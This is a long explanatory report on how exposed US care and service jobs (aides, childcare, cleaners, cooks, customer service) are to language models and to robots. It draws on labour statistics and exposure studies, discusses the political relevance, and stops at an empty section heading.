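# Which care and service jobs resist automation, and why it matters politically

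## The jobs and the basic terms

Care and service workers look after children and frail adults, clean, cook, wait at tables and answer customers. They hold well over 15 million jobs in the United States, most of which pay far less than the national median. Many of these jobs also seem hard to automate. Language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can read and write text, hold spoken conversations and operate computers. These abilities are useful in an office but little help in lifting someone out of a bath. Robots could in principle do the lifting, but they are a separate technology with its own problems.

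So it makes more sense to ask which care and service jobs resist which technology than to ask whether the work as a whole is safe from automation. The political question is whether people want different things from government depending on which groups of workers lose jobs to AI and which keep them. They might want limits on how companies build AI, rules on how employers use it, or money for people who lose work.

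### Which jobs

Direct care workers, the largest group, are paid aides who help older or disabled people with daily living, at home or in an institution. The National Council on Aging, in *A New Era of Care* (2026), counts 5.4 million of them, more than the country's 4.7 million registered nurses. About 3.2 million of these aides work in home care.

Childcare workers come next, along with cleaners (hotel housekeepers, maids, janitors), cooks, and waiters and waitresses, also called servers in American statistics. Domestic workers, who work in someone else's private household, are harder to count because official statistics spread them across several occupations. Nannies fall under childcare. Live-in housekeepers fall under the Bureau of Labor Statistics category *Maids and housekeeping cleaners*, which also includes hotel and hospital staff. Private household cooks hold only 35,400 of the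 2.7 million cook jobs.

Other service employees work by phone or at a desk. They include customer service representatives, who handle complaints, take orders and answer questions, as well as receptionists, reservation agents and hotel desk clerks. People often group them with cleaners and cooks when talking about "the service sector", though the two kinds of work have little in common.

### Employment, pay and projected growth

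The Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that counts American jobs, publishes a new ten-year projection every year. In the latest, *Employment Projections* (2026), it expects total employment to grow 3.5 percent between 2025 and 2035, down from 10.9 percent in the previous decade. Of the 22 major occupational groups, it expects healthcare support, which includes aides, to grow fastest, at 13.3 percent. It expects office and administrative support to shrink fastest, by 4.0 percent or 752,100 jobs, and names automation tools, "including those powered by AI", among the reasons for the decline.

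The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2026) noted in January that home health and personal care aides were already the largest occupation in the economy. The Bureau now projects another 847,300 of these jobs by 2035 in *Fastest growing occupations*, about one in seven of all the jobs it expects the economy to add. *Occupations with the largest job declines* lists childcare workers, along with customer service representatives and receptionists. The table also includes figures from the Bureau's profiles of *Cooks*, *Waiters and Waitresses* and *Information Clerks*.

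| Occupation | Jobs, 2025 | Median annual pay, 2025 | Projected change, 2025–35 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home health and personal care aides | 4,677,100 | $35,800 | +18.1% |
| Cooks | 2,705,800 | $36,640 | +7% |
| Waiters and waitresses | 2,284,400 | $35,230 (with tips) | +2% |
| Childcare workers | 1,010,300 | $34,980 | −2.0% |
| Food preparation workers | 908,500 | $35,320 | −3.0% |
| Customer service representatives | 2,666,000 | $44,770 | −5.3% |
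| Receptionists and information clerks | 947,500 | $38,010 | −1.7% |
| Hotel, motel and resort desk clerks | 264,600 | $35,070 | +2% |
| Reservation and ticket agents | 120,100 | $44,390 | +3% |
| All occupations | 170,280,800 | $50,980 | +3.5% |

The available figures for cleaners come from different years. The Department of Labor's O*NET OnLine page *Maids and Housekeeping Cleaners* gives a median wage of $35,510 for 2025. Janitors earned a median of $35,930 in 2024, according to an older edition of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Occupations with the most job growth*. The same edition lists about 2.4 million janitor jobs in 2023, with projected growth of 3.1 percent by 2033.

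The pay column somewhat overstates what these jobs pay in a year. The Bureau's annual figure is in effect an hourly wage multiplied by a full-time year of 2,080 hours, but part-time work is common in nearly all of these occupations. Its wage survey also leaves out the self-employed and people whom private households employ directly, so many nannies and housekeepers are missing. Data USA's *Maids & housekeeping cleaners* puts the average yearly wage in that occupation at $26,329 in 2024, about $9,000 below the O*NET median for 2025. Short hours probably explain much of that gap.

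The growth column needs even more careful reading. In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) impacts on employment projections*, the Bureau says it assumes technology will advance at about its historical pace unless there is convincing evidence otherwise, and that it does not intend the results as a forecast. It calls the uncertainty about AI "very high". The customer service projection shows how cautious this method is. The Daily Herald, using the Bureau's own wage survey, reported that employment of customer service representatives fell by 130,180, or 4.8 percent, in the year to May 2025. The Bureau projects a loss of 141,800 over the whole following decade. One year's drop does not establish a trend, and offshoring or self-service websites could have contributed to it as well as AI, but a reader should treat the projected 5.3 percent decline as a mild scenario.

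Projected job growth doesn't measure resistance to automation either. The Bureau expects childcare employment to shrink slightly, but doesn't list childcare among the fields where it expects AI to change employment. It projects 34.6 percent growth for data scientists, who work with software all day. Hotel desk clerks and reservation agents gain a few jobs because the Bureau expects people to travel more. Jobs grow 12 percent for restaurant cooks and 1 percent for fast-food cooks, while short-order cooks lose 5 percent of their jobs, mostly because restaurants are replacing them with more versatile cooks. For waiters, the Bureau does cite technology, specifically ordering kiosks, which need neither a language model nor a robot arm.

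Turnover matters as much as growth in care work. The Bureau's profile of *Home Health and Personal Care Aides*, which uses the previous projections, for 2024–34, forecast about 765,800 openings for aides each year. Net growth accounts for only about a tenth of them. The rest arise mainly because aides leave, often for jobs that pay slightly more; the National Council on Aging mentions retail and fast food. Employers with this much turnover are usually short of staff before they introduce any automation.

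Other rich countries staff care differently. The OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries, counted about five long-term care workers for every 100 people aged 65 or over across its members in the late 2010s, and more than ten in Norway and Sweden. Families do more of the work unpaid where there are fewer paid workers, so the size of this workforce depends on public spending and custom as well as on how many people need help.

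### Who does the work

Women do most of this work. They make up 84.5 percent of maids and housekeeping cleaners, according to Data USA, and the National Council on Aging describes the home care workforce as "overwhelmingly female and increasingly older". Pay is low enough that 36 percent of home care workers live in or near poverty, and about half rely on public benefits.

People of colour and immigrants are also over-represented in direct care. In recent years PHI, a research and advocacy group for direct care workers, has estimated that roughly six in ten of these workers are people of colour and more than a quarter are immigrants. More broadly, the Roosevelt Institute's *Who Makes Up the Labor Force* describes how Americans without a college degree are less likely to be white than graduates and, in the growing industries, are clustered in low-paying service jobs.

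The migrant share directly affects labour supply. Axios' *The top-growing jobs in the country* (2026) notes that other reports link slower American job growth to a steep fall in immigration over the past year or so. Fewer arrivals could leave care agencies shorter of staff. That would give them a stronger reason to try machines, but would also make it less likely that a machine would put anyone out of work.

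### A job as a bundle of tasks

Economists who study automation usually break a job into tasks and ask whether a machine can do each one, rather than whether it can do the whole job. An aide's working day, put together here from the duties in the Bureau's profile, shows why.

A home care worker arrives at eight, helps an elderly man out of bed, then bathes and dresses him. She checks his pulse and temperature, puts on a load of laundry and cooks a breakfast that suits his diet. She phones to arrange his ride to the doctor. Before leaving, she writes up the visit and tells her supervisor that his skin looks sore. In the afternoon she shops for a second client, a woman with an intellectual disability, helps her practise using the washing machine, and drives her to see friends.

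**Exposure** is the share of a job's tasks that a technology could affect, or the degree to which the technology could affect the abilities the job requires. A language model could help this aide with the phone call, the written record, and perhaps the menu and the shopping list, so those tasks make up her *language-model exposure*. Her *robot exposure* is her exposure to autonomous machines that sense and act in the physical world. It would include the laundry, the lifting and the cooking if such machines worked well in an ordinary home. A count of tasks can mislead because a two-minute phone call weighs as much as a forty-minute bath unless the researcher adjusts for time or importance.

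The Bureau began publishing its own *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* (2026) in August. TechInformed stresses that the ranking shows which occupations have more tasks that AI can assist with or complete, not which jobs will disappear.

**Automation** means a machine does a task in the worker's place. If the agency's software books the ride to the doctor by itself, it has automated one of the aide's tasks, but she still has a full day's work.

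**Augmentation** means using technology to help workers without replacing them. For example, a home care aide dictates her notes in the car, software turns them into a tidy record, and she checks it. The National Council on Aging expects AI in home care to mostly augment workers, because the tasks are physical, personal and tied to a particular client, though it adds that the evidence is early. Tiffany Hsieh of Jobs for the Future, a workforce organisation, told the Council that physical care tasks "remain irreplaceable for now". The Council campaigns for older people and for better care jobs, so it has reasons to favour this conclusion, but its argument about the tasks holds regardless of those reasons.

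**Displacement** is the loss of a job, or of hours or openings, because a machine does the work. Augmentation can cause it as easily as automation can. Suppose the note-taking software saves each aide half an hour a day. The agency could let aides spend that time with clients, or it could add a client to every round and hire fewer aides, which would reduce the number of jobs without any dismissals. The outcome depends on how many clients are waiting and who pays for the hours. Aides can also suffer *indirect displacement* when automation elsewhere sends more jobseekers into their line of work or leaves families with less money to pay for care.

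O\*NET is the US Department of Labor's database of occupations. Its public site, O\*NET OnLine, describes each occupation by its tasks, abilities, skills, work activities and working conditions. Researchers who measure exposure commonly go through these entries one by one and judge whether a given technology could do or help with each.

### Similar pay, opposite risks

"Low-wage service work" groups jobs by pay, which is a poor guide to what a machine can do. The median receptionist earns only about $2,200 a year more than the median aide. Customer service representatives earn more, though still less than the national median. They earned $19.08 an hour in 2023, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Customer Service Representatives*, while aides earned $16.78 an hour in 2024. Neither job usually requires more than a high school diploma and some short training.

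Nearly everything a call-centre agent does passes through a headset and a screen, so a language model can be applied to it. Most of an aide's day, by contrast, is spent in a client's bathroom, kitchen or car. Other jobs combine both kinds of work. Restaurant customers can order from a kiosk or a phone, but someone still has to carry the plates, and a hotel clerk handles both bookings and guests at the desk.

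The distinction matters for politics as well as economics. If a pollster asks "service workers" how they feel about AI and reports one average, that average combines the views of people who may lose their jobs to AI with the views of people whose main worry could be that the newly unemployed will apply for their jobs.

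## How exposed these jobs are to language models

The best-known ranking of occupations by automation risk appeared years before ChatGPT. *The Future of Employment* (Frey and Osborne, 2013; journal version 2017) estimated a probability of computerisation for each of 702 American occupations, meaning the chance that computers or computer-controlled machines could do the job. It gave personal care aides 0.74 and customer service representatives 0.55. Measures built around language models reverse that order, rating customer service representatives as more exposed than care aides.

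### Why the 2013 ranking did not last

Frey and Osborne labelled 70 occupations by hand as computerisable or not, then used a statistical model to extend those labels to the rest, based on features such as the finger dexterity and persuasion each job needs. Personal care aides were not among the 70, so their 0.74 probability of computerisation is extrapolated from other occupations. Home health aides got 0.39, although the two jobs overlap so much that official projections now treat them as one. Such a wide gap between nearly identical jobs is a good reason not to rely on either figure.

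The model's estimates also contradicted some of the hand labels. American Action Forum's *Understanding Job Loss Predictions From Artificial Intelligence* points out that the researchers had labelled restaurant servers as not automatable, yet the model gave them a 94 percent probability of automation. Maids and housekeeping cleaners had the same label and came out at 69 percent. Childcare workers, who also had that label, stayed low at 8.4 percent.

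Statistical noise is only part of the explanation. Frey and Osborne were scoring every kind of computerisation, including robots. They justified their high scores for service jobs by citing the growing market for service robots and people's shrinking advantage in mobility and dexterity. In *Future of Employment Presentation Slides*, they listed social intelligence, creativity, and "perception and manipulation" as human abilities they expected to hold computers back. Creativity turned out to be a weak barrier to language models. In 2013, they gave writers and authors a probability of computerisation of only 0.038, and mathematicians 0.047, but both now rank among the occupations most exposed to language models.

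According to the same slides, warehouses, hospitals and airports would have automated workers long before homes did. That prediction is hard to reconcile with a score of 0.74 for aides, many of whom work in clients' homes, but it has held up better than the score.

Some jobs' rankings changed little. Receptionists had a 0.96 probability of automation and hotel desk clerks 0.94, and people who study language models still worry about front-desk work. Manual service jobs fell sharply in the ranking, while well-paid writing and analysis jobs rose sharply.

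### Scoring a job by its tasks

Most later work draws on a score from *GPTs are GPTs* (Eloundou, Manning and colleagues, 2023), a paper by researchers at OpenAI and the University of Pennsylvania. *GPTs are GPTs* classifies the 19,265 tasks in O\*NET by whether a language model could cut the time a person needs by at least half without lowering the quality. Tasks are directly exposed if a chatbot such as ChatGPT could do this alone. Those that would first require someone to build extra software around the model have a separate label, here called "software-assisted". All other tasks count as unexposed. Human raters and GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, both labelled the tasks.

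The usual summary, which the authors call β (beta), gives software-assisted tasks half weight because somebody has to pay for the software:

β = (directly exposed tasks + ½ × software-assisted tasks) ÷ all tasks

Suppose an aide and a customer service agent, both hypothetical, each have ten equally weighted tasks. A chatbot alone can speed up one of the aide's tasks, writing up the visit. It needs added software to speed up two more, booking a ride to the doctor and reminding the client to take her medicine, so each counts as half a task. The aide's exposure score is (1 + 0.5 × 2) ÷ 10 = 0.2. The agent has six tasks that a chatbot alone can speed up and three that need added software, for a score of (6 + 0.5 × 3) ÷ 10 = 0.75.

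Eloundou and colleagues also report a low version of the score, which counts only direct exposure, and a high version, which counts software-assisted tasks in full. The aide would score 0.1 on the low version and 0.3 on the high version, and the agent would score 0.6 and 0.9.

Weighting all tasks equally makes the aide look more exposed than she is. Suppose her three exposed tasks take 20 minutes each in an eight-hour day. Her time-weighted score is then (20 + 0.5 × 40) ÷ 480, or about 0.08. If software halved the time for all three, it would save her half an hour. Eloundou and colleagues found that weighting tasks by importance made little difference to their overall results. They admit, though, that unweighted scores produce some strange rankings, such as fairly high exposure for barbers. Pew Research Center (2023) put barbers in its low-exposure group with childcare workers.

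In the human ratings, exposure rises with the preparation a job requires. It averages 0.06 for the O\*NET group of jobs that require the least, which includes food preparation workers and dishwashers, and 0.47 for the group that typically require a bachelor's degree, such as graphic designers and database administrators. Better-paid occupations also tend to score higher, whereas Frey and Osborne found that automation risk fell as pay and education rose.

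The second-lowest group averages 0.16. It includes hospital orderlies, who move patients, as well as customer service representatives and bank tellers, so the average is a poor estimate for any one of these jobs.

The ratings are rough. Human raters and GPT-4 gave the same label only about two-thirds of the time. The human raters knew language models well but came from a narrow range of occupations, and the researchers themselves labelled the activities that clearly needed physical effort or dexterity. An experienced aide might have split up her job differently, but she probably wouldn't have said that a chatbot could halve the time it takes to bathe someone.

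### Scoring a job by its abilities

Edward Felten, Manav Raj and Robert Seamans built an older measure based on abilities instead of tasks. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, they asked people in an online survey whether each of ten AI applications was related to the abilities that jobs require. The more a job depends on abilities that AI can already reproduce, the higher it scores.

This method scores the abilities a job requires, so it rates care work differently from a task count. Aides and call-centre agents both need to understand speech, which raises the exposure scores of both jobs. But aides also need strength, balance and coordination, which have little to do with language AI. An ability score can capture skills missing from task lists, but it can't show which parts of an aide's day are exposed.

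### Scores based on what people do with AI

Both methods measure what AI could do. Anthropic's *Labor market impacts of AI* (March 2026) introduced "observed exposure", which adds evidence from use of the company's Claude models. A task counts only if Eloundou and colleagues rated it feasible and Claude's work-related traffic includes enough of it. Anthropic gives full weight to work that Claude does on its own and half weight to work where it assists a person, then adjusts for each task's share of the job.

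Computer programmers have the highest coverage, at 75 percent of their work, followed by customer service representatives. Thirty percent of American workers, including cooks, bartenders and dishwashers, have no measured coverage because their tasks appeared too rarely to meet the minimum. Some of them may well still use Claude, for example to scale up a recipe.

Even in office work, people use language models far less than seems possible. Anthropic gives the example of authorising drug refills and passing prescription details to pharmacists, a task that Eloundou and colleagues rated as fully exposed. Anthropic agrees that a model could speed it up, but had not seen Claude doing it. Legal limits and the need for specific software or human checks can all delay adoption.

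Usage logs also seldom record the user's occupation, which matters when measuring care work. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) show in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* how this distorts the results. More than 15 percent of ChatGPT conversations are classified as editing written material, but only 2.4 percent of workers have jobs for which O\*NET lists that task. If an aide asks a chatbot to tidy her visit notes, the classifier may well file the conversation under editing, where it adds nothing to the measured exposure of care work.

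### The government's four categories

In August 2026, the Bureau of Labor Statistics introduced exposure categories that combine five sources. Three are estimates of what AI could do, made by Felten's team, Eloundou's team, and a third group that applied the Eloundou rules using an older OpenAI model. The other two are based on how people use Claude and Microsoft's Copilot.

The Bureau first converts each source's scores into percentile ranks, then takes the median rank across the three theoretical sources and, separately, across the two usage sources. A clustering algorithm uses these two medians to sort occupations into low, moderate, high and very high exposure. TechInformed reports that 206 of the 831 occupations the Bureau classified, about a quarter, have very high exposure. Customer service representatives are among them.

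Because the categories are relative, an occupation can become more exposed without changing category if other occupations also become more exposed. The Bureau warns that a "low" rating does not mean a job is safe from future technology.

The Bureau's five sources also provide less independent confirmation than they seem to. *AI and Jobs* (2025), from the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank, treats consistency across its own set of five exposure measures as a reason for more confidence in its findings. Three of the Bureau's five sources, however, draw on the Eloundou team's work. One is the original study, the third group borrowed its rules but produced separate ratings, and Anthropic excludes tasks that the original rated infeasible. A mistaken rating of a care task in the original can therefore carry over into Anthropic's measure, while a flaw in the rules could affect all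 three.

The theoretical scores are also out of date because they assume AI from mid-2023 at the latest. Models have since become much better at spoken conversation and at operating a computer, so much of the "added software" that earned only half weight now exists. This supports using the high version of the Eloundou score, which widens the gap between the invented aide and the invented agent from 0.55 to 0.6. Better models raise both scores, but they raise the agent's more because they can help with more of the agent's tasks.

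### Lower-income workers in exposed jobs

Higher-paid jobs tend to be more exposed, but many people in lower-income households also work in highly exposed occupations. In a Federal Reserve Bank of San Francisco study, *On-the-Job Exposure to AI Among Lower-Income Workers*, Kneebone and Holmes (2025) ranked occupations by how much they rely on activities that AI could help with or take over. The top quarter, which they classed as highly exposed, employed 30.6 million workers. More than 6 million of these workers, or 20 percent, live in households with less than 80 percent of the median income in their area.

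Half of those 6 million work in office and administrative support, compared with a third of all highly exposed workers. Secretaries, receptionists and office clerks are the most common jobs. More than one in five of these lower-income office workers are in health care and social assistance, so a clinic's receptionist may be highly exposed while an aide at the same clinic is not.

Only about one in eight of the study's 48.9 million lower-income workers holds a highly exposed job, compared with more than one in six workers overall. Some of the classifications are debatable. For example, the exposed group includes cashiers, but their most obvious replacement is a self-checkout machine, which doesn't need a language model.

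### How well models do the written work

Exposure scores don't measure whether a model's work is good enough to use. Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides* by turning more than 6,000 O\*NET tasks into short, realistic assignments and giving them to 41 language models. People with at least six months' experience in the occupation graded the answers from 1 to 9, without being told that a machine had written them. A grade of 7 or more meant a manager could use the answer without edits.

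Overall, 60 percent of answers passed. The results by type of work are surprising at first:

| Type of work | Answers usable without edits |
|---|---|
| Healthcare support (includes aides) | 68.0% |
| Building and grounds cleaning | 66.8% |
| Personal care and service (includes childcare) | 65.5% |
| Food preparation and serving | 64.8% |
| Office and administrative support | 63.9% |
| Legal | 49.8% |

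Models did slightly better on care and cleaning tasks than on office tasks. But the researchers had already removed work that a model could not do as text, so the 68 percent pass rate applies to an aide's paperwork, not to lifting or bathing. The two kinds of job differ in how much written work they contain. If the pass rates held for the two invented workers, models would produce usable results for about two of the aide's ten tasks and nearly six of the agent's.

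The test was also easier than real care work in that each assignment came with all the information needed to complete it. On a real visit, the aide first has to notice that a client's skin looks sore or that yesterday's lunch is still in the fridge. Software can then turn that observation into a clear note.

In another respect, the results understate what models can do now, because the newest models tested date from August 2025. Mertens and colleagues found that leading models' success rate on tasks lasting about an hour and a half rose from 60 to 70 percent in just over a year. They estimate that models would succeed on 88 to 97 percent of such text-based tasks by 2030 if that pace continued.

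### Who uses AI at work

Bick and colleagues asked workers directly, which avoided the problem with usage logs. In four survey rounds of about 5,000 American adults each, between August 2025 and May 2026, they showed employed respondents the ten most important activities for their occupation. Respondents marked the ones they did, and then the ones for which they regularly used generative AI. By the last round, 45 percent of workers used it for their job in some way.

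The table sets their results beside the 2013 probabilities and some of the newer ratings.

| Occupation | 2013 probability | Newer exposure rating | Workers using generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare workers | 0.08 | Low (Pew Research Center) | – |
| Cooks, outside private households | 0.81–0.96 | No measured coverage (Anthropic) | – |
| Maids and housekeeping cleaners | 0.69 | – | 11.3% |
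| Janitors | 0.66 | – | 13.8% |
| Receptionists | 0.96 | Top quarter (Kneebone and Holmes) | 7.6% |
| Customer service representatives | 0.55 | Very high (Bureau of Labor Statistics) | 30.1% |
| Public relations specialists | 0.18 | 0.81 (Eloundou and colleagues) | 80.4% |
| Computer programmers | 0.48 | Highest coverage (Anthropic) | 81.2% |

Receptionists use generative AI less than hotel maids do, although Bick and colleagues would have expected 54 percent of receptionists to use it, based on the high version of the Eloundou score. The expected figure for customer service representatives was 61 percent. Bick and colleagues suggest that clerical workers may have weaker technology skills or little incentive to experiment, and that standard procedures and rules on confidential data may also limit use.

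Workers may also report low use because their employers automate tasks without involving them. The survey records whether people use AI themselves. If a clinic buys a system that answers its phones, the receptionist may never use it and would truthfully say she doesn't use AI. Anthropic increasingly sees customer service tasks in traffic that other companies' software sends to Claude automatically, which fits this explanation. Low use by workers is therefore weak evidence that their jobs are safe, especially where employers can install the technology without them.

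Use and exposure are both low for maids and janitors. Figures for individual occupations may still be unreliable, because Bick and colleagues included occupations with as few as 20 respondents. For example, they report that 49 percent of laundry and dry-cleaning workers use generative AI, which is hard to reconcile with the rest of the table.

Across occupations, the ability score from Felten's team predicts AI use best, accounting for 53 percent of the variation, compared with 40 percent for β. Neither score predicts individual use well, because occupation accounts for less than a fifth of the variation among workers in whether they use AI. A pollster who gives every respondent the exposure score of their occupation will therefore misjudge many people's actual experience of the technology.

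### Which parts of care work are exposed

Writing notes is the part of these jobs most clearly exposed to language models. But only 14.6 percent of workers who prepare health or medical documents use generative AI for that task, according to Bick and colleagues, about half the rate that exposure scores would predict. The figure covers everyone who does this work, not just aides. Privacy and liability may explain the low use, since a mistake in a care record can hurt someone.

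Scheduling is exposed too, though the agency's office does much of it. When an aide calls in sick, somebody has to find a replacement who is free, lives close enough and has the right training. Software that can read messages and make phone calls could do most of that, so the coordinator's job is more exposed than the aide's, although the aide may end up taking instructions from the software.

A talking device can remind a client to take her tablets at nine, which might replace a short visit made mainly for that purpose. But it can't open a stiff bottle, and it can't easily tell whether she swallowed the tablet or put it in her pocket. An aide on a longer visit does all three tasks while making breakfast.

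Judging how a client is doing is at most partly exposed to language models. Only 4.2 percent of workers who evaluate the condition of patients or clients use generative AI for that task. A model could compare this week's notes with last week's and flag a change, but it would still depend on what the notes record.

### Does empathy protect a job?

Many people expect conversation, the remaining part of care, to be the safest from automation. Frey and Osborne treated social intelligence as a barrier to computerisation and gave mental health counsellors a 0.005 probability of being automated. Eloundou and colleagues were less certain. Their human raters and GPT-4 tended to have trouble rating areas such as counselling, where a model could in theory help but rules or customs call for human judgement or empathy.

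Experiments with chatbots have since weakened the argument that empathy is a barrier to automation. In *Randomized Trial of a Generative AI Chatbot for Mental Health Treatment* (2025), Michael Heinz and colleagues at Dartmouth tested a chatbot called Therabot on about 200 adults with symptoms of depression, anxiety or eating disorders. Over several weeks, depression symptoms among its users fell by about half on average, more than in a waiting-list group. Users rated their bond with the program about as highly as patients usually rate theirs with a human therapist.

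The comparison with a waiting list shows that the chatbot was better than no treatment, and many people who need therapy get none. It doesn't show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist. Staff also monitored the conversations and could step in, so the work still involved people.

The evidence on companionship is more mixed. Julian De Freitas and colleagues, in *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), found that talking to a companion chatbot eased loneliness about as much as talking to another person, at least in the short run. In a four-week experiment with nearly 1,000 people in 2025, researchers at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI found that the heaviest users of ChatGPT were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end. Participants chose how much to use it, so heavy use may have been a result of loneliness as well as a cause of it.

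None of these experiments compared a chatbot with a paid aide, and a frail client who has known her aide for years may want something that a few weeks of text chat cannot measure. Still, the results make it hard to argue that software cannot offer comforting conversation. Aides' jobs would look considerably less secure if empathy were all that protected them.

An aide's conversation is also tied to her other work. She chats to a client while washing his hair, partly to keep him calm. If a chatbot took over the chatting, the wash would take just as long, or perhaps longer if he became anxious. The exposure scores miss this because they treat the parts of a job as independent, a limitation the Bureau of Labor Statistics acknowledges in its sources. The workers most at risk from a good chatbot are those who provide little besides conversation, such as counsellors who work by text and companions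 whom families pay mainly to sit and talk.

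## How exposed these jobs are to robots

A chatbot might take over an aide's notes, phone calls and small talk, but only a robot could take over her lifting, washing, cooking and cleaning. Scores that measure jobs' exposure to language models leave out these physical tasks almost entirely, so researchers have begun to build separate scores for robots. Two appeared in 2026. Researchers at MIT and New York University started from the abilities each job requires, while researchers at Anthropic started from the tasks that robots can already do.

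### Scoring jobs by their abilities

Sartor, Seamans and Thompson (2026), in *How exposed is work to robotics?*, adapted the ability-based method that Seamans had developed with Felten and Raj for software. They compiled a list of 16 robot capabilities from 78 academic, industry and standards documents. These include grasping objects, moving over the ground, sensing touch and force, and physically assisting people. A language model then rated, from 0 to 4, how closely each capability relates to each of the 52 human abilities in O\*NET, such as manual dexterity or speaking clearly. Sartor and colleagues averaged 20 ratings for each pairing and divided by four to get a relatedness score between 0 and 1.

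Adding up the 16 relatedness values for one ability gives R, a measure of how much robotics has to do with that ability:

R = sum of the ability's relatedness to each of the 16 capabilities

An occupation's raw score is a weighted average of R over all 52 abilities. The weights come from O\*NET, which rates how important each ability is to the job (up to 5) and what level of it the job demands (up to 7):

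weight = (importance ÷ 5) × (level ÷ 7)

raw score = sum of (R × weight) ÷ sum of weights

Last, the researchers subtract the average raw score of all occupations and divide by the standard deviation. A final score of 0 means an occupation is average, and a score of 1 means it is one standard deviation above average.

Suppose an aide needed only speaking, with a weight of 0.4, and trunk strength and manual dexterity, with weights of 0.3 each. These abilities have R values of 1.54, 2.08 and 7.00, so the aide's raw score would be 0.4 × 1.54 + 0.3 × 2.08 + 0.3 × 7.00, or about 3.3. A truck driver might need spatial orientation (R = 11.75) and precise control of a machine (R = 7.39), with weights of 0.4 each, and speaking, with a weight of 0.2. The driver's raw score would be about 8.0. In the actual ranking, heavy truck drivers are among the ten most exposed occupations.

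Some of the R values fit care work poorly. One of the highest, 7.80, is for O\*NET's "problem sensitivity", the ability to tell that something is wrong. An aide uses this ability when she notices that a client's skin looks sore, so it raises her job's measured exposure to robots. The value is high because Sartor and colleagues told the language model to assume the robot already had each capability, and to ignore cost, reliability and whether today's machines come close to having it.

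They then compared their scores with Felten's language-model scores for broad families of jobs:

| Job family | Workers in the comparison | Robot score | Language-model score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building and grounds cleaning and maintenance | 4.5 million | 0.69 | −1.12 |
| Food preparation and serving | 9.7 million | 0.22 | −0.77 |
| Healthcare practitioners (includes nurses) | 7.9 million | 0.06 | 0.12 |
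| Healthcare support | 2.1 million | 0.00 | −0.36 |
| Personal care and service (includes childcare) | 2.9 million | −0.06 | −0.34 |
| Office and administrative support | 17.4 million | −0.69 | 0.69 |

Across all 22 job families, exposure to robots falls almost exactly as exposure to language models rises. Construction is the most exposed to robots and the least exposed to language models, and computer work is close to the reverse. Healthcare support and personal care are the only families that don't score above average on either measure.

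Robot exposure is usually higher in low-paid jobs and lower in jobs done mostly by women. Care work is both low-paid and done mostly by women, so its pay suggests a higher exposure score while its workforce suggests a lower one.

These numbers only rank jobs. Healthcare support's robot score of 0.00 means it is about as exposed as the average occupation, and it could have that score whether robots could do most work or hardly any. Seven people who rated 50 of the pairings put them in much the same order as the language model did, but rated 82 percent of them higher. Sartor and colleagues therefore tell readers to trust the order of the scores and not their level. They also call the scores an upper bound because the scores don't account for price, safety rules or the limits of current hardware.

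Even the ranking of occupations mostly reflects how physical each job is. As a check, Sartor and colleagues built a much cruder index that gave one point to each of the 19 physical and movement abilities in O\*NET and none to the other 33. It ranked occupations in almost the same order, with a correlation of 0.93. The long list of robot capabilities adds detail for jobs such as airline pilot, but not much for cleaners or cooks.

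### The missing aides

The table lists 2.1 million workers in the healthcare support family. Official statistics include home health and personal care aides in that family, and these aides alone hold about 4.7 million jobs, so the table must leave them out.

The likely cause is a change in occupation codes. Both sets of scores cover 774 occupations, but Felten's uses an older version of the official classification, and 92 codes have no match. A 2018 revision gave home health aides and personal care aides new codes and moved personal care aides from the personal service family to healthcare support. The same problem seems to have removed workers from other families. The computer and mathematical family has only 200,000 workers in the comparison, a small fraction of the Americans who work in computing.

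So the 0.00 probably describes medical assistants, dental assistants and similar jobs. Aides do more lifting and housework than dental assistants, which could put their robot score above the family's average. Sartor and colleagues name only the 20 highest and 20 lowest occupations on their full list, none of which is a care job. If aides are on the full list, they rank somewhere between 21st and 754th.

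### What robots can already do, and where

Anthropic's *What work can robots do?* (2026), by Russell Legate-Yang and Maxim Massenkoff, is more informative about care because it considers where the work happens. It covers about 900 occupations and 19,000 tasks. It used the company's Claude model to assess whether robots demonstrated so far could do each physical task, and in what kind of setting. A Korean news report, 최 (2026), *로봇, 육체 업무 74% 수행 가능⋯사람보다 싼 일은 0.3%에 그쳐*, describes the three kinds of setting: places designed for the robot, such as an assembly line; tidy and fairly predictable places, such as a warehouse; and places that are hard to predict, such as a road.

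Americans spend 46 of every 100 working hours on physical tasks. Robots can do 34 of those hours, about three-quarters, in at least one kind of setting. But they can do only about one of them in unstructured settings, which are places that nobody has arranged for machines. Private homes, where most aides work, are unstructured. A robot that can fold towels on a laboratory table therefore counts toward the 34 hours even though it is not yet useful in a client's bedroom.

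Legate-Yang and Massenkoff found that driving and warehouse jobs are highly exposed, whereas robots can do little of a nurse's work, even in a highly controlled setting. The Korean report attributes this to nurses' direct contact with patients and the delicate work they do with their hands. Aides also work this way when they wash, dress and lift people, as do childcare workers for much of the day. But aides also do laundry and cooking, which are closer to things robots have done, so they are probably somewhat more exposed than nurses. Cleaners and cooks should be more exposed than aides or nurses, at least if they repeat a few tasks in a fixed layout, as in a fast-food kitchen.

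Sartor and colleagues compared the two measures across 774 occupations and found a correlation of 0.78. The measures disagreed most about jobs such as dentist, oral surgeon and optometrist, whose robot exposure is high when judged by workers' abilities but near zero when judged by what robots have done. All three jobs involve very precise work on a living person. A steady hand gets the same ability score whether it works on a circuit board or a jaw, so these scores are least trustworthy for jobs that involve touching people.

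The Anthropic figures are rough too. 中村 (2026), in *ロボットは、人より安く働けるか*, a Japanese trade report, points out that they are estimates, not workplace measurements. Claude also rated the time each task takes, and in some cases it inferred what robots could do from a similar task. That is risky in care, because moving a patient is similar to moving a heavy box only in terms of weight.

Legate-Yang and Massenkoff also found that, over the past 50 years, wages and employment fell further in the jobs most exposed to robots than in other jobs. Each year over that period, robots became able to do about 2 percent of the physical work they could not do before. At that pace, the quarter of physical work that robots still cannot do anywhere would halve in about 35 years.

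The link between exposure to robots and lower wages and fewer jobs doesn't prove that robots caused the losses, since many of the exposed jobs were in factories, which also lost work to imports. Care workers are still not well paid, even though their jobs have low exposure.

### From bed to shower

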